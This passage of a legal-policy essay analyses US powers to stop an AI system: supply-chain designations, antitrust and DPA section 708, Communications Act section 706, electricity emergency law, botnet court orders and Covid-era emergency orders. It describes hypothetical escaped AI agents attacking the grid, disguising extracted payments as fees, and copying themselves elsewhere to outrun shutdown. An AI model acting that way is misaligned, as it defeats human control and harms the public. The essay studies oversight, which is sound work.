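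The appeals court in Washington considered only whether the Pentagon could keep Claude out of its own supply chain. In April, it refused to suspend the designation after weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference with military purchasing during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In September, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department had "ample support" for treating Claude as a risk that the statute covers, and that Hegseth had not violated the statute or the Constitution.

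The statutes also differ in scope. The one in the San Francisco case defines a supply-chain risk as sabotage or subversion by an adversary, while the 2018 law refers to "any person", which is easier to apply to an American supplier that disagrees with its customer. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by the technology trade association CCIA, criticises the September ruling for widening what counts as a risk and creating uncertainty for contractors. Notice & Comment observes that the Pentagon could have wound down its relationship with Anthropic through ordinary procurement channels but chose a rarely used statute instead. Under that statute, the order took effect before Anthropic could respond and was reviewed by a court reluctant to interfere.

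### What a refusal to buy can stop

After the September ruling, the Pentagon could keep Claude out of its systems and out of the work contractors do for it, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic's other customers could still use the same models. If a model is dangerous to the public, removing it from the Pentagon does little to reduce that danger.

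The wider ban that Lin blocked could have cost Claude its servers without anyone ordering a shutdown. Amazon supplies much of the computing power on which Claude runs, and it is also a defence contractor. If every contractor had to choose between the Pentagon and Anthropic, Amazon might have chosen the Pentagon. A contractor boycott is therefore a potentially powerful indirect kill switch, and a defence secretary could use it without showing that the model had endangered anyone. That is a good reason for courts to keep the government's power to stop buying from a supplier separate from the power to stop other companies dealing with it.

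Refusing to buy is also slow. The Pentagon's deadline for removing Claude would have run out on September 2, and even the expedited appeal took until September 25. Other governments can also make their own purchasing decisions. Fredly reported in *Newsom signs order requiring AI companies to prevent misuse* that on March 30 Governor Newsom ordered California's information-security chief to review federal supply-chain designations and, where they seemed improper, to help state agencies keep buying from the affected companies.

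### Whether competitors could agree to slow down

A government that cannot order a halt might instead let companies agree on one, but antitrust law makes this difficult. Courts treat an agreement among competitors to limit output as illegal almost automatically, and they rarely accept a good motive as a defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe buildings. A pact between AI companies to delay new models could be challenged on the same grounds.

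On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They alleged that the companies' leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that safety work need not wait for one. Public statements alone are weak evidence of a conspiracy, because rivals can make similar speeches without promising one another anything. Companies can also legally ask the government for a law together. The subscribers would have a much stronger case if the companies had coordinated their release dates.

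Section 708 of the Defense Production Act could provide much of what Amodei asked for, without a new law. It works in stages:

1. The president finds that conditions "may pose a direct threat to the national defense or its preparedness programs".
2. A senior official consults the attorney general and the head of the Federal Trade Commission, and then invites companies to talks under published rules. Government staff chair the meetings and keep a transcript.
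3. The official certifies that the agreement is necessary for the national defence. The attorney general has to find that no arrangement less harmful to competition would achieve the same purpose.
4. The agreement takes effect for up to five years, and the antitrust authorities monitor it.

A company sued under federal or state antitrust law can defend itself by showing that it followed an agreement made under section 708 of the Act. No one who acted in order to violate antitrust law can use this defence. A separate defence covers contracts that a company breaks while carrying out the agreement in an emergency. Section 708 is one of the few parts of the Act that do not expire, so it would stay in force if the temporary parts lapsed.

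Presidents still make the required finding, as Trump did on June 11, 2026, to address shortages of rocket motors and other munitions parts, according to Reuters' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act for munitions, supply chains* (2026). Like earlier agreements on oil tankers, cargo ships and pandemic supplies, that effort was meant to increase or share out production, whereas a slowdown would restrict it. The Act's text requires only that an agreement "help provide for the national defense", and a pause while companies repaired weaknesses in the power grid would fit that phrase well. A general promise to build less capable models would be harder to defend, because the Pentagon wants capable models and the attorney general would have to explain why no milder measure would do.

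Section 708 would not help the companies in the September suit, because it protects only agreements and talks that the government has initiated. The process is also slow. After Trump declared a national emergency over Covid-19 in March 2020, the government took until August to put a voluntary agreement on medical supplies into effect. However, companies could agree in advance on what each would do if one of their models began attacking other computers. They might then stop within hours, with legal protection already in place. Section 708 would not force any company to join.

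## Networks and electricity: Section 706 and the power grid

If a company refuses to stop an AI system, the government could try to cut off the company's network connection or electricity, which other companies supply. The president's main power over networks is Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934, which critics sometimes call the "internet kill switch". Federal emergency powers over electricity come mostly from the Federal Power Act, which Congress wrote to keep electricity flowing.

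### What Section 706 allows

In the U.S. Code's *Title 47—Telecommunications § 606*, Section 706 has the heading "War powers of President". Its four main subsections have different triggers:

| Subsection | When the president can use it | What he can do |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | During a war | Give essential messages priority on any carrier's network |
| (b) | During a war | Use the armed forces to stop people from physically obstructing communications |
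| (c) | After proclaiming a war, a threat of war, a public peril or disaster, or another national emergency, or to preserve US neutrality | Suspend or amend federal rules for radio equipment, close radio stations and remove their equipment, or let a government department run them |
| (d) | After proclaiming a war or a threat of war | Do the same to "any facility or station for wire communication" |

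A president could therefore close a radio station because of an earthquake or a cyberattack, but could close a wire facility only because of a war or the threat of one. JURIST's *No Congressional Approval Needed* (2025), a commentary warning about the breadth of Section 706, describes the powers as available in wartime or a national emergency. That is accurate for closing radio stations but not wire facilities. Data centres connect to the internet mainly by cable, so the stricter wire rule would cover most of their connections.

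Congress does not vote on the proclamation. The wire powers can last until six months after the war or threat ends. The statute lets Congress end them sooner by concurrent resolution, but that check is probably invalid under *INS v. Chadha* because the president does not sign such resolutions. A 2012 executive order lets the director of the White House science office exercise most of these powers only after the president has issued the necessary proclamation.

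The government has to pay for any facility it uses or controls. The president sets the amount, and an owner who thinks it too low receives 75 percent of it and can sue for the rest. The payment rules do not mention owners whose facilities the government simply closes. Those owners would have to rely on the Fifth Amendment, as the gold-mine owners did without success in 1958. Under the section, a company that disobeys risks a fine of up to $5,000, which is small for a large company. An individual risks up to a year in prison, or up to 20 years for intending to injure the United States or help a foreign nation.

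### From telephone lines to the "internet kill switch"

Congress authorised Abraham Lincoln to take over telegraph lines in January 1862. In July 1918, during the First World War, it passed a resolution that let the president take over telephone lines as well. Woodrow Wilson took over the country's telephone and telegraph systems at the end of that month and put the postmaster general, Albert Burleson, in charge. After the armistice, Burleson set new long-distance rates. South Dakota sued to stop telephone companies from charging those rates within the state because its regulators had not approved them.

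The companies won in *Dakota Central Telephone Co. v. South Dakota* (1919). The Supreme Court held that Congress had given the president complete control of the lines, so states could not regulate rates. It also declined to consider whether the war had required a takeover, because it saw that as a complaint about how the president had used his discretion, which judges could not correct.

The ruling is the nearest thing to a precedent for Section 706(d), although it concerned the 1918 resolution. It suggests a court would not examine whether a proclaimed threat of war was real. A court could still decide what counts as a wire facility, just as the Supreme Court decided in 2026 that regulating imports does not include taxing them.

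The government returned the lines to their owners in 1919. For the next two decades, presidents had lasting emergency power only over radio. They had used that power in April 1917 to close amateur stations. In a June 1941 memorandum on censorship, the Department of Justice (1941) advised that the president could close any radio station once he had proclaimed a national emergency. Amateur operators went off the air again that December, the day after the attack on Pearl Harbor.

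Congress extended Section 706 to wire communications on January 26, 1942, seven weeks after the attack on Pearl Harbor. President Franklin Roosevelt (1942) invoked the new power on March 6 but did not take over the telephone companies, as Wilson had. In 1947 Congress declared the wartime emergencies over for the purposes of this section but left the power in place. In 1951 it widened the radio provision to cover any transmitter that might help an enemy navigate.

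Section 706's power over wire communications attracted little attention until June 2010, when Senators Joe Lieberman, Susan Collins and Tom Carper introduced a cybersecurity bill that would have let the president declare a cyber emergency and order the operators of critical networks to take protective measures. Critics called it an internet kill switch. The sponsors answered that Section 706 already gave the president broader power and that a modern law would make him less likely to use it. In January 2011 the Egyptian government cut off most of the country's internet access during mass protests, which reinforced the nickname. The sponsors' next version expressly denied anyone the authority to shut down the internet, but neither bill passed.

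After the London transport bombings of July 2005, American officials worried that someone might use a phone to set off a bomb, so they agreed with mobile carriers on Standard Operating Procedure 303. Under this procedure, state or federal homeland-security officials can decide to cut off mobile service in a tunnel or across a city. A federal coordination centre asks questions to check that the shutdown is necessary, then confirms the request to the carriers. An AI shutdown procedure would need a similar check, because a forged order could itself cause an outage.

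The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, asked the Department of Homeland Security for the text of the procedure in 2012. The year before, San Francisco's BART transit system had turned off mobile service in some stations to hamper a protest. A district judge ordered the department to release the text, but the federal appeals court in Washington reversed the order in *EPIC v. DHS* (2015) because publication could reasonably be expected to endanger someone's life. The case was about whether the text could be kept secret, so the appeals court did not decide which law, if any, authorises such a shutdown.

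In September 2020 Senator Rand Paul and a bipartisan group of colleagues introduced a bill to remove the shutdown powers from Section 706, but it died without a vote. Gigafact's *Does president have broad powers over communications networks during wars and emergencies* notes that by the time of the bill, some people read the section as a kill switch for the whole internet.

### Whether a data centre is a wire facility

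The Communications Act defines wire communication as the transmission of "writing, signs, signals, pictures, and sounds of all kinds" by wire, cable or a similar connection. The definition also covers the facilities, apparatus and services "incidental to such transmission", including the receipt, forwarding and delivery of messages.

That breadth is the government's best argument. The servers behind a hosted model receive a question by cable and send an answer back the same way, so a president could call the data centre a facility for receiving and delivering messages. There is little doubt that internet traffic itself is communication by wire. Comcast accepted this about its own internet service when it fought the Federal Communications Commission over internet regulation in 2010.

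A developer would answer that what the model does between receiving a question and sending an answer is computing. A 2005 ruling helps that argument. The commission had ordered manufacturers to build anti-copying technology into television receivers, and the American Library Association sued. The appeals court in Washington held that the commission's general authority over wire and radio communication covered receiving equipment only while it was taking part in a transmission, and not what the set did with a programme afterwards. By the same reasoning, a president could close a data centre's network equipment but not its processors.

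The Act's newer provisions support the same reading. In 1996 Congress defined an "information service" as a capability for storing, transforming or processing information "via telecommunications". A chatbot fits that definition well, which separates processing from transmission. An order to switch off a commercial data centre under a 1942 law about telephone and telegraph lines would also invite a challenge under the major questions doctrine.

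The developer probably has the better reading, but winning might gain it little, because the cables that serve a data centre are plainly wire facilities. In a war or a proclaimed threat of war, a president could order those cables closed and cut off a hosted model's users everywhere. The model would keep running without a connection, and every other customer in the building would also be disconnected. The order would not affect copies of an open-weight model on people's own computers, or models inside products that work offline.

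A president might try to avoid the war requirement by using the radio provision, because computers emit electromagnetic radiation and have to meet federal limits on interference. But he can close such a device only if it could serve as a navigational aid from more than five miles away, and he can amend the commission's rules only in ways the commission could amend them itself. If he closed cables in a peacetime emergency, he would be in roughly the same legal position as Truman in 1952, because Congress reserved that power for war.

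Almost nobody has litigated these questions. No court has applied the wire provision to a data centre, and Congress last substantively amended Section 706 in 1951. A company challenging an order would have to rely on cases about telephone rates and television sets.

### The Brown University ladder

Colgan and colleagues doubt that officials could cut the power to an escaped AI system fast enough. They sort the possible responses into six levels, each less precise and more disruptive than the one below it.

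| Rung | Response | Who acts | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detect the problem | The developer or the firm using the model | Nobody notices in time |
| 2 | Disconnect the system and cancel its credentials | The developer or cloud company | Records of its access are incomplete |
| 3 | Shut down the model | The developer | The developer does not control every copy |
| 4 | Shut down the facility | The data centre's operator | The operator refuses or is out of reach, and a court order takes time |
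| 5 | Force network companies to disconnect the facility | Internet carriers, exchanges and the data centre's landlord | Many companies have to act, and the legal powers are unsuitable or untested |
| 6 | Cut the grid connection | The utility, grid operator or government | Backup power, or computers outside US jurisdiction |

Section 706 belongs on the fifth rung. It would let one official command all the network companies at once, but only during a war or a threat of war.

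Officials would reach the sixth rung only if the others had failed. Colgan and colleagues give four ways that could happen: the developer will not act, the developer cannot act, the monitoring is compromised, or people cannot agree quickly enough that they have lost control. Officials would also have to find the right building, and knowing where a model was trained would not tell them where it was running. Running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so the sites that could run one are more numerous, smaller and harder to detect than the sites that could have trained it.

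According to Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue* (2026), electricity law was not written to handle an urgent need to disconnect an industrial facility from the grid. The rules also assume that danger from a customer's premises stays nearby, whereas a data centre in one state could be the source of an attack on hospitals in another. States regulate local electricity service, and a utility usually has a duty to serve every customer who pays. It can disconnect a building at once if the wiring is dangerous, but not normally because the customer's computers are harming someone else's.

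Cutting data centres off from the grid might not stop their machines, because they have backup generators and batteries. Colgan and colleagues point to two recent events in which backup power kept data centres running after they lost grid power.

A sudden disconnection is also a problem for the grid, which has to balance supply and demand from second to second. *3 GW Off PJM, Again* (Savalia, 2026) reports that in 2026 data centres cut their demand by about 3 gigawatts within seconds on PJM, the grid that serves much of the mid-Atlantic and Midwest. A similar episode in 2024 had already prompted an investigation by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which sets standards for the grid. Savalia expects mandatory rules that would make data centres stay connected through minor disturbances. An official who ordered a large data centre off the grid would therefore need the grid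 operator's help to do it safely, which is another reason to settle the procedure in advance.

Colgan and colleagues accept that cutting the power would be useless against a system that could re-establish itself elsewhere faster than people could detect it and issue an order. They regard the grid as only a weak backup to a court order, even when officials can identify the hardware.

### The Energy Department's emergency powers

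Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act is the emergency power the Energy Department uses most often. It allows the energy secretary to require "generation, delivery, interchange, or transmission of electric energy" during a war or when the secretary finds an emergency. The listed grounds are a sudden increase in demand, shortages of electricity, fuel, water or equipment, and "other causes".

Most orders under the section have kept power plants running, sometimes in breach of pollution limits. In the longest case described in the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Power Act*, two coal-fired units in Virginia operated under a series of orders from June 2017 to March 2019 while a utility built a transmission facility.

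In 2026 the Department of Energy began applying Section 202(c) to data centres. As Winter Storm Fern approached the Carolinas in January, Duke Energy asked for permission to use its customers' backup generators. The department's *Order No. 202-26-07*, issued on January 26, took effect immediately and ran through January 30. It let Duke direct data centres and other large customers to run their generators as a last resort before cutting off customers, or once cuts had begun. Hospitals, emergency call centres, water plants and similar facilities were exempt. The Texas grid operator had received the same authority two days earlier (Department of Energy, *Federal Power Act Section 202(c)*, 2026). During a heatwave in July, officials told East Coast data centres to use their backup generators (Hale, *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave*, 2026). An October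 order again allowed a power company to move large customers to backup power (Combs, *Emergency order by US to 'prevent blackouts' could affect data centres*, 2026).

These orders show that the federal government can change within hours how a private data centre gets its power. But they were meant to free electricity for other customers while the computers kept running. To stop an AI system, an official would need an order that also turned off the generators. The verbs in section 202(c) all concern supplying electricity, and none obviously covers withholding it from one customer.

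The department could try to rely on "other causes", but that became harder in September. In May 2025, just before the J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan was due to retire, the department had ordered Consumers Energy to keep it open. Michigan's regulators and the regional grid operator had already approved the closure. *The President and the Power Grid* (Klass and Owen, 2026) describes the administration's use of the section to stop coal plants from retiring as a sharp break with earlier practice. Michigan, two other states and several environmental groups challenged the order.

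They won on September 11, when the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, decided *People of the State of Michigan v. United States Department of Energy* (2026). Judge Cornelia Pillard wrote that the section applies when a substantial electricity shortfall threatens and the department, rather than the states, has to act immediately. According to a passage of the court's opinion quoted in *Court rejects DOE ‘emergency’ order delaying coal plant retirement as overstep* (Howland, 2026), the department's broader reading of "emergency" would invite "frequent federal interventions" and threaten the stability of the energy market. An AI agent that was disabling power plants might meet Pillard's test, but one that was breaking into banks would not.

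The ruling came almost 16 months after the first Campbell order. If an order based on a doubtful reading of the statute cut off a data centre's electricity, the operator could wait about as long for a final ruling, though a court might suspend the order sooner.

Congress added a more suitable power in 2015. Under 16 U.S.C. § 824o–1, the president can identify a "grid security emergency" in writing. Such emergencies include malicious acts, carried out by electronic communication, that disrupt or are about to disrupt systems essential to the high-voltage grid's reliability. The energy secretary can then issue emergency orders "with or without notice, hearing, or report". An order lasts up to 15 days, and the secretary can renew it only if the president makes a new written finding. The president must notify Congress promptly but does not need its consent.

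Such orders can bind any "owner, user, or operator" of critical electric infrastructure. A large data centre that takes power directly from the high-voltage network is arguably a user. If an AI agent in that data centre were attacking the grid, the secretary could plausibly order the operator to shut down the machines and their backup power. This is the closest federal electricity law comes to an AI shutdown power, and the 15-day limit is a sensible safeguard.

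It has two large gaps. First, the secretary can order only what he judges necessary to protect or restore the grid's reliability, so an attack on hospital computers would not be enough. Second, the word "malicious" is easy to satisfy if a criminal told the agent to attack, but if the agent attacked unprompted while pursuing some harmless task, the operator could argue that nobody had acted maliciously. A court might well side with the government when the grid was in danger, but a dispute over the meaning of malice could waste the first hours of an emergency.

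### Court orders against botnets

Outside a grid emergency, officials would have to persuade a judge. They have done this many times to stop botnets, networks of computers that criminals have infected and control remotely. A botnet poses some of the same problems as an escaped AI agent, because it runs on other people's machines and the person responsible is often unknown or abroad.

Private companies as well as the government can bring these cases. In February 2010 Microsoft sued the unnamed operators of the Waledac botnet in a federal court in Virginia. The judge issued a temporary restraining order before the operators knew about the case. The order required VeriSign, which manages addresses ending in .com, to disable 277 internet addresses through which the operators controlled the infected machines. If the operators had received notice, they could have moved to new addresses.

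The Justice Department went further against the Coreflood botnet in April 2011. Relying on statutes that allow injunctions against fraud and illegal interception, it obtained an order from a federal court in Connecticut allowing it to replace the criminals' control servers with its own. When infected private computers contacted the new server, it sent them a command to stop running the malicious program. The government had not asked the computers' owners for permission. Within about ten days, contacts from infected machines in the United States had fallen by almost 90 percent.

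A 2016 change to the federal rules on search warrants made such operations easier by letting one magistrate judge authorise investigators to enter damaged computers remotely when the machines are in five or more judicial districts. In April 2021 a court in Houston issued a warrant that let the FBI remove hacking tools from hundreds of servers running Microsoft's email software. Many of the owners learned of the removal afterwards.

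Colgan and colleagues are right that courts take time, but in these cases the investigation took most of it. A judge can sign an order the day officials ask for it. Investigators can need months to work out which machines to name and to be confident that their action will not damage them. In an AI emergency, they might have to do that work in a few hours.

An order to a data centre's operator can cover more than an order to a utility, because the operator controls the generators and the computers as well as the grid connection. An operator that refused would risk punishment for contempt of court.

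The government would still need a legal wrong for the judge to stop. In the scenario that Colgan and colleagues describe, the rogue agent extracts payments and labels them consulting fees, which looks like fraud. But fraud requires a person who intends to deceive, and the firm that deployed the agent may not have known what the agent was doing. The government could argue that the firm commits fraud if it lets the agent continue after learning the facts. A state could instead sue over a public nuisance, which often does not require proof of intent. Neither approach has been tested on an autonomous AI agent, but a judge might accept either for a few days while the parties prepared fuller arguments.

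Judges can also require help from companies that have done nothing wrong. In 1977 the Supreme Court allowed a judge to make the New York Telephone Company help the FBI record the numbers that suspects dialled, because the burden on the company was small. Switching off a rented server is a similarly small burden. The law is less settled when the government wants a company to create something new. In February 2016 a magistrate judge in California ordered Apple to write software that would help the FBI unlock a dead gunman's iPhone. Apple challenged the order. The FBI found another way into the phone six weeks later, so no appeals court ruled on the question. A developer without a working shutdown mechanism could raise Apple's objection during an emergency, which is a practical reason to require the mechanism beforehand.

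## Public-health and workplace emergency orders in court

Courts have rarely considered the government's emergency powers over networks and electricity, but since 2020 they have often considered its health powers. During the Covid-19 pandemic, federal agencies kept cruise ships in port, stopped landlords from evicting tenants, made travellers wear masks, and told large employers to have their workers vaccinated or tested. The lawsuits that followed are good evidence of how long an emergency order can last when its legal basis is doubtful.

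### What section 361 allows

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main federal public-health agency, based its orders on section 361 of the Public Health Service Act of 1944 (42 U.S.C. 264). The section's first sentence broadly authorizes officials to make the regulations they judge "necessary to prevent the introduction, transmission, or spread of communicable diseases" from abroad or from one state to another. The second sentence allows them to carry out those regulations through inspection, fumigation, disinfection, sanitation, pest extermination, the destruction of infected or contaminated animals and articles, "and other measures". Later subsections let the CDC detain travellers it reasonably believes to be infected.

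The CDC can act under this section without a presidential declaration or a vote in Congress, but its own rules require it to first find that a state's measures are inadequate. Anyone who disobeyed the eviction order risked up to a year in jail and a fine of up to $250,000.

Lawyers disagree about whether the list limits the broad sentence before it. In *Alabama Association of Realtors v. Department of Health and Human Services* (2021), the U.S. Supreme Court treated the list as a guide to the kind of measure Congress had in mind, which limited the CDC to similar measures. Justice Stephen Breyer, dissenting, thought the list added to the agency's power by letting it act on private property. He quoted a drafter who told Congress in 1944 that the list was there to "expressly authorize" inspections and other steps in enforcing a quarantine. The testimony is good evidence for Breyer's reading,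 but that reading would let the CDC order anything it considered necessary, and the government's lawyers could not name any other limit.

The question had seldom come up before 2020. Officials had mostly used the section to quarantine infected people and to ban the sale of animals that spread disease, such as small turtles carrying salmonella.

### How long four orders lasted

A different agency issued the workplace rule under a different statute. The day counts below run from the date an agency issued or published each order to the date a court ended or suspended it.

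| Order | Date of order | Date a court stopped it | Days in force | Main ground |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eviction moratorium | September 4, 2020 | August 26, 2021 | 354, leaving out a short lapse | Section 361 did not authorise it |
| Conditions on cruise ships | October 30, 2020 | July 23, 2021, in Florida only | 266 | Section 361 did not authorise it, and the CDC acted arbitrarily |
| Masks for travellers | February 3, 2021 | April 18, 2022 | 439 | Section 361 did not authorise it, and the CDC skipped public comment |
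| Vaccination or testing at work | November 5, 2021 | November 6, 2021, and again on January 13, 2022 | 28, in two periods | The statute covers dangers of work, not public health in general |

In March 2020 Congress banned evictions from federally backed housing for 120 days. After that ban lapsed, the CDC imposed a wider one, protecting tenants anywhere in the country who declared they could not pay. A district judge in Washington ruled on May 5, 2021 that section 361 did not authorise the CDC's ban, but she suspended her ruling during the appeal. Landlords had to obey the ban for almost four more months, apart from a few days.

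They nearly won in June, when four justices voted to let the judge's ruling take effect. Justice Brett Kavanaugh agreed that the CDC had exceeded its authority, but voted to leave the ban in place because it had only a few weeks left to run. It expired on July 31. Three days later the CDC issued a nearly identical ban for counties with high infection rates. The Court ended that ban after 23 days, by a vote of six to three.

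The majority reasoned that the listed measures deal with the disease itself, by finding, isolating or destroying it, while an eviction spreads disease across state lines only if the tenant moves to another state while infected. The majority also wanted clearer authority from Congress for an order that covered at least 80 percent of the country. Breyer answered that the statute plainly allows quarantines, which restrict people more than a limit on evictions restricts landlords. That is true, but, as in the 2026 tariff case, a power to impose one severe measure does not always include milder measures of a different kind.

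The cruise-ship order looked legally safer, since officials have quarantined ships for centuries. Members of the industry's main trade group voluntarily stopped sailing on March 13, 2020, and the next day the CDC ordered the remaining companies to stop. The CDC renewed the order three times, and no court blocked it before it expired at the end of October. The agency then replaced it with conditions for sailing again. A ship that had a laboratory, completed a simulated voyage and obtained a certificate could make restricted trips of up to seven days.

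Florida sued over the CDC's conditions in April 2021. By June, only two of an estimated 59 eligible ships had certificates. In *State of Florida v. Becerra* (2021), the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida compared the conditions with past quarantines. In the nineteenth century, officials seldom held a ship for longer than symptoms took to appear, typically five to twenty days. The CDC's restrictions were on course to last more than 19 months. According to The Capitolist, Judge Steven Merryday also thought the agency was relying on "stale data", because more than half of American adults had since been vaccinated.

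Merryday granted an injunction on June 18 for ships using Florida's ports but delayed it for a month (The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, 2021). A federal appeals court blocked the injunction on July 17, hours before it was due to start. Six days later the same judges let it take effect (Shepardson, 2021, *U.S. Court Reverses Course (Again) On Florida's Suspension of CDC Cruise Restrictions*). By then the CDC had been restricting cruises for 496 days.

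The mask rule covered planes, trains, buses, ships and the places where people board them. In *Health Freedom Defense Fund v. Biden* (2022), the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida had to decide whether wearing a mask is a form of "sanitation". Judge Kathryn Kimball Mizelle found two relevant meanings in dictionaries from the 1940s, cleaning something and keeping it clean, and a mask fits only the second. She concluded from the other words in the statute's list that Congress had meant the first, and wrote that a mask "cleans nothing". The government stopped enforcing the rule on the evening of the ruling, according to *U.S. stops enforcing mask rules on planes* (Schlangenstein, 2022).

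Mizelle's reading is less convincing than the Supreme Court's in the eviction case. A mask stops droplets passing between people, so it acts on the disease much more directly than a ban on evictions does. The government appealed to protect the CDC's power to take such steps in future, according to The Regulatory Review's *Last Federal Mask Mandate Standing* (2022), but the appeal ended without a ruling on that power. The public-health emergency ended on May 11, 2023, and the rule would have ended with it. On June 22, Judge Wilson (2023), in *Health Freedom Defense Fund v. President of the United States*, declared the case moot and vacated Mizelle's ruling. Network for Public Health Law's *The CDC Transportation Mask Mandate and Mootness* (2023) concludes that nobody knows whether the CDC could issue such a rule again.

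A court can decide a dispute over an expired order if the same people are likely to face the same order again. Wilson did not expect a repeat of the Covid-19 orders, since people usually compare Covid-19 with the influenza pandemic of 1918, about a century earlier. An AI company would have a better argument for getting a decision after an order expires, because officials who have shut down one of its models could plausibly do the same to the next.

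### The workplace rule

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) can issue an emergency temporary standard, a workplace rule that takes effect as soon as the agency publishes it. OSHA must show that workers face "grave danger" from harmful substances or new hazards, and that the rule is necessary to protect them. It had used this power nine times before the pandemic. Opponents challenged six of those rules in court, and courts upheld only one in full.

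President Biden announced the vaccination-or-testing rule on September 9, 2021. OSHA took 57 days to write and publish it, even though it used an emergency procedure. The rule covered about 84 million people, and opponents sued in every regional federal appeals court. One of those courts suspended the rule the day after publication. Another revived it on December 17, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Stays OSHA Vaccination and Testing Standard* (2022). OSHA then promised not to penalise any employer before January 10, so it could have enforced the rule for only three days before the Supreme Court suspended it again.

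In *NFIB v. OSHA* (2022), the U.S. Supreme Court held 6–3 that Congress had given OSHA power only over the dangers of work. Covid-19 was not a danger of most workers' jobs, the majority reasoned, because people could also catch it at home, at school or at a football match. The dissenters replied that a virus is a "new hazard" and that nothing in the statute limits the agency to dangers that exist only at work. The government estimated that the rule would save more than 6,500 lives. The majority declined to weigh those lives against the cost to employers because it thought elected officials should make that choice.

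On the same day, the justices let a vaccination requirement for health workers take effect, according to the American Health Law Association's *Supreme Court Allows Health Care Worker Vaccine Mandate* (2022). It applied to hospitals and other facilities that accept federal health-insurance money. The health department had long required these facilities to control infections as a condition of payment, so the new rule looked like an extension of its usual work.

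The majority in *NFIB v. OSHA* also accepted that OSHA could protect people who work with the virus or in unusually cramped places, because those dangers come from the job. The agency lost because it used a 1970 workplace law to vaccinate much of the adult population. The CDC lost for a similar reason when it used a 1944 quarantine law to regulate rent.

The CDC's orders lasted much longer than OSHA's partly because opponents were slower to sue. Florida waited more than five months to challenge the cruise conditions, and so did the plaintiffs in the mask case. An AI developer losing revenue every hour could sue within days, so the mask rule's 439 days are a poor guide to how long an AI shutdown would last. But the developer might decide not to sue, as Anthropic decided in June 2026.

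### From Jacobson to the Diocese of Brooklyn

*Jacobson v. Massachusetts* (1905) is still the leading case on whether a health order violates constitutional rights. During a smallpox outbreak in 1902, the board of health in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ordered residents to be vaccinated. Henning Jacobson refused, and a court fined him $5. The Supreme Court upheld the state law behind the order and left it to the legislature to decide whether vaccination was the best way to stop smallpox.

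In May 2020 the U.S. Supreme Court refused to block California's limits on attendance at religious services. Chief Justice John Roberts cited *Jacobson* and wrote that judges should give officials wide latitude while so much about the disease was uncertain. Six months later, in *Roman Catholic Diocese of Brooklyn v. Cuomo*, the Court voted five to four to block New York's limits on worship. Governor Andrew Cuomo had issued them 50 days earlier, on October 6, according to *Roman Catholic Diocese of Brooklyn, New York v. Cuomo* (2020) by Gibson Dunn, the law firm that represented the diocese.

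New York allowed no more than 10 worshippers in the worst-affected areas and 25 in the next worst, even in churches with a thousand seats, while a large shop nearby could have hundreds of customers inside. The majority wrote that "even in a pandemic, the Constitution cannot be put away and forgotten". Justice Neil Gorsuch added that the argument for deferring to officials had depended on the emergency being new, and no longer held after most of a year. He also thought lower courts had relied too heavily on *Jacobson*, in which the penalty was small and people could apply for an exemption.

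The change was partly due to the Court's new membership. Justice Amy Coney Barrett had joined in October, replacing Ruth Bader Ginsburg, who had voted to leave California's limits in place. Barrett's vote decided the New York case. Kavanaugh voted with the majority but wrote that judges owe health officials substantial deference.

The Court ended the eviction ban in August 2021 even though the danger had not been shrinking steadily and the country had about 150,000 new infections a day. The justices pointed out that Congress had had several weeks' warning that the ban would need a new law. In the later workplace case, Gorsuch noted that Congress had had nearly two years to act. Judges seem to give officials more room when the legislature has not had time to respond, but they can stop doing so while the emergency continues.

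Governor Cuomo had eased the limits on the Brooklyn churches shortly before the Supreme Court ruled. The majority blocked the limits anyway because he could have restored them at any time. Legion LegalTech could have made the same argument about the June export-control order.

An AI shutdown could raise the same comparison problem as New York's order. If officials shut down one model but leave equally dangerous ones online, the developer will ask a judge to make them explain the difference. New York had to meet an especially strict test because its order restricted worship, but the Administrative Procedure Act also requires an agency to give a reasonable explanation for its decision.

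### An outbreak that began with an AI model

Suppose someone used an AI model to design a dangerous virus and then released the virus. Section 361 would clearly apply to the disease, so the CDC could isolate infected travellers and destroy contaminated samples and equipment. Using Section 361 to take the model offline would be much harder to justify.

The government could argue that section 361 allows it to prevent the "introduction" of a disease as well as its spread, and that another criminal might use the model to start a second outbreak. This connection is more direct than the one between evictions and infection. But several things would still have to happen between the model's answer and the first patient, and the model is not itself infected or contaminated. To illustrate the limits of the CDC's power, the Supreme Court asked whether the agency could order telecommunications companies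 to provide free high-speed internet so that people could work from home, and plainly expected the answer to be no.

A judge would therefore probably rule against the CDC. The order might still last long enough to be useful, since the developer of a hosted model could obey it within hours and Kavanaugh was willing to tolerate a legally doubtful order for a few weeks. The CDC could not expect the same patience if it renewed the order.

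Health officials have firmer power over laboratories. Laboratories that hold the most dangerous viruses, bacteria and toxins must register with the government and stop using these agents if officials suspend their registration. In July 2019 the CDC suspended the registration of the Army's research institute at Fort Detrick, Maryland, over safety failings that included its treatment of waste water, and the institute stopped its research on those agents. The CDC could do the same to a registered laboratory whose equipment an AI system was misusing, but this would not shut down the AI system.

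If an AI agent disabled hospital computers, patients might die, but section 361 would not apply because there would be no communicable disease. The health secretary can declare a public-health emergency under section 319 of the same Act. That declaration releases money and makes it possible to relax some hospital rules, but it does not give the secretary power to close a business.

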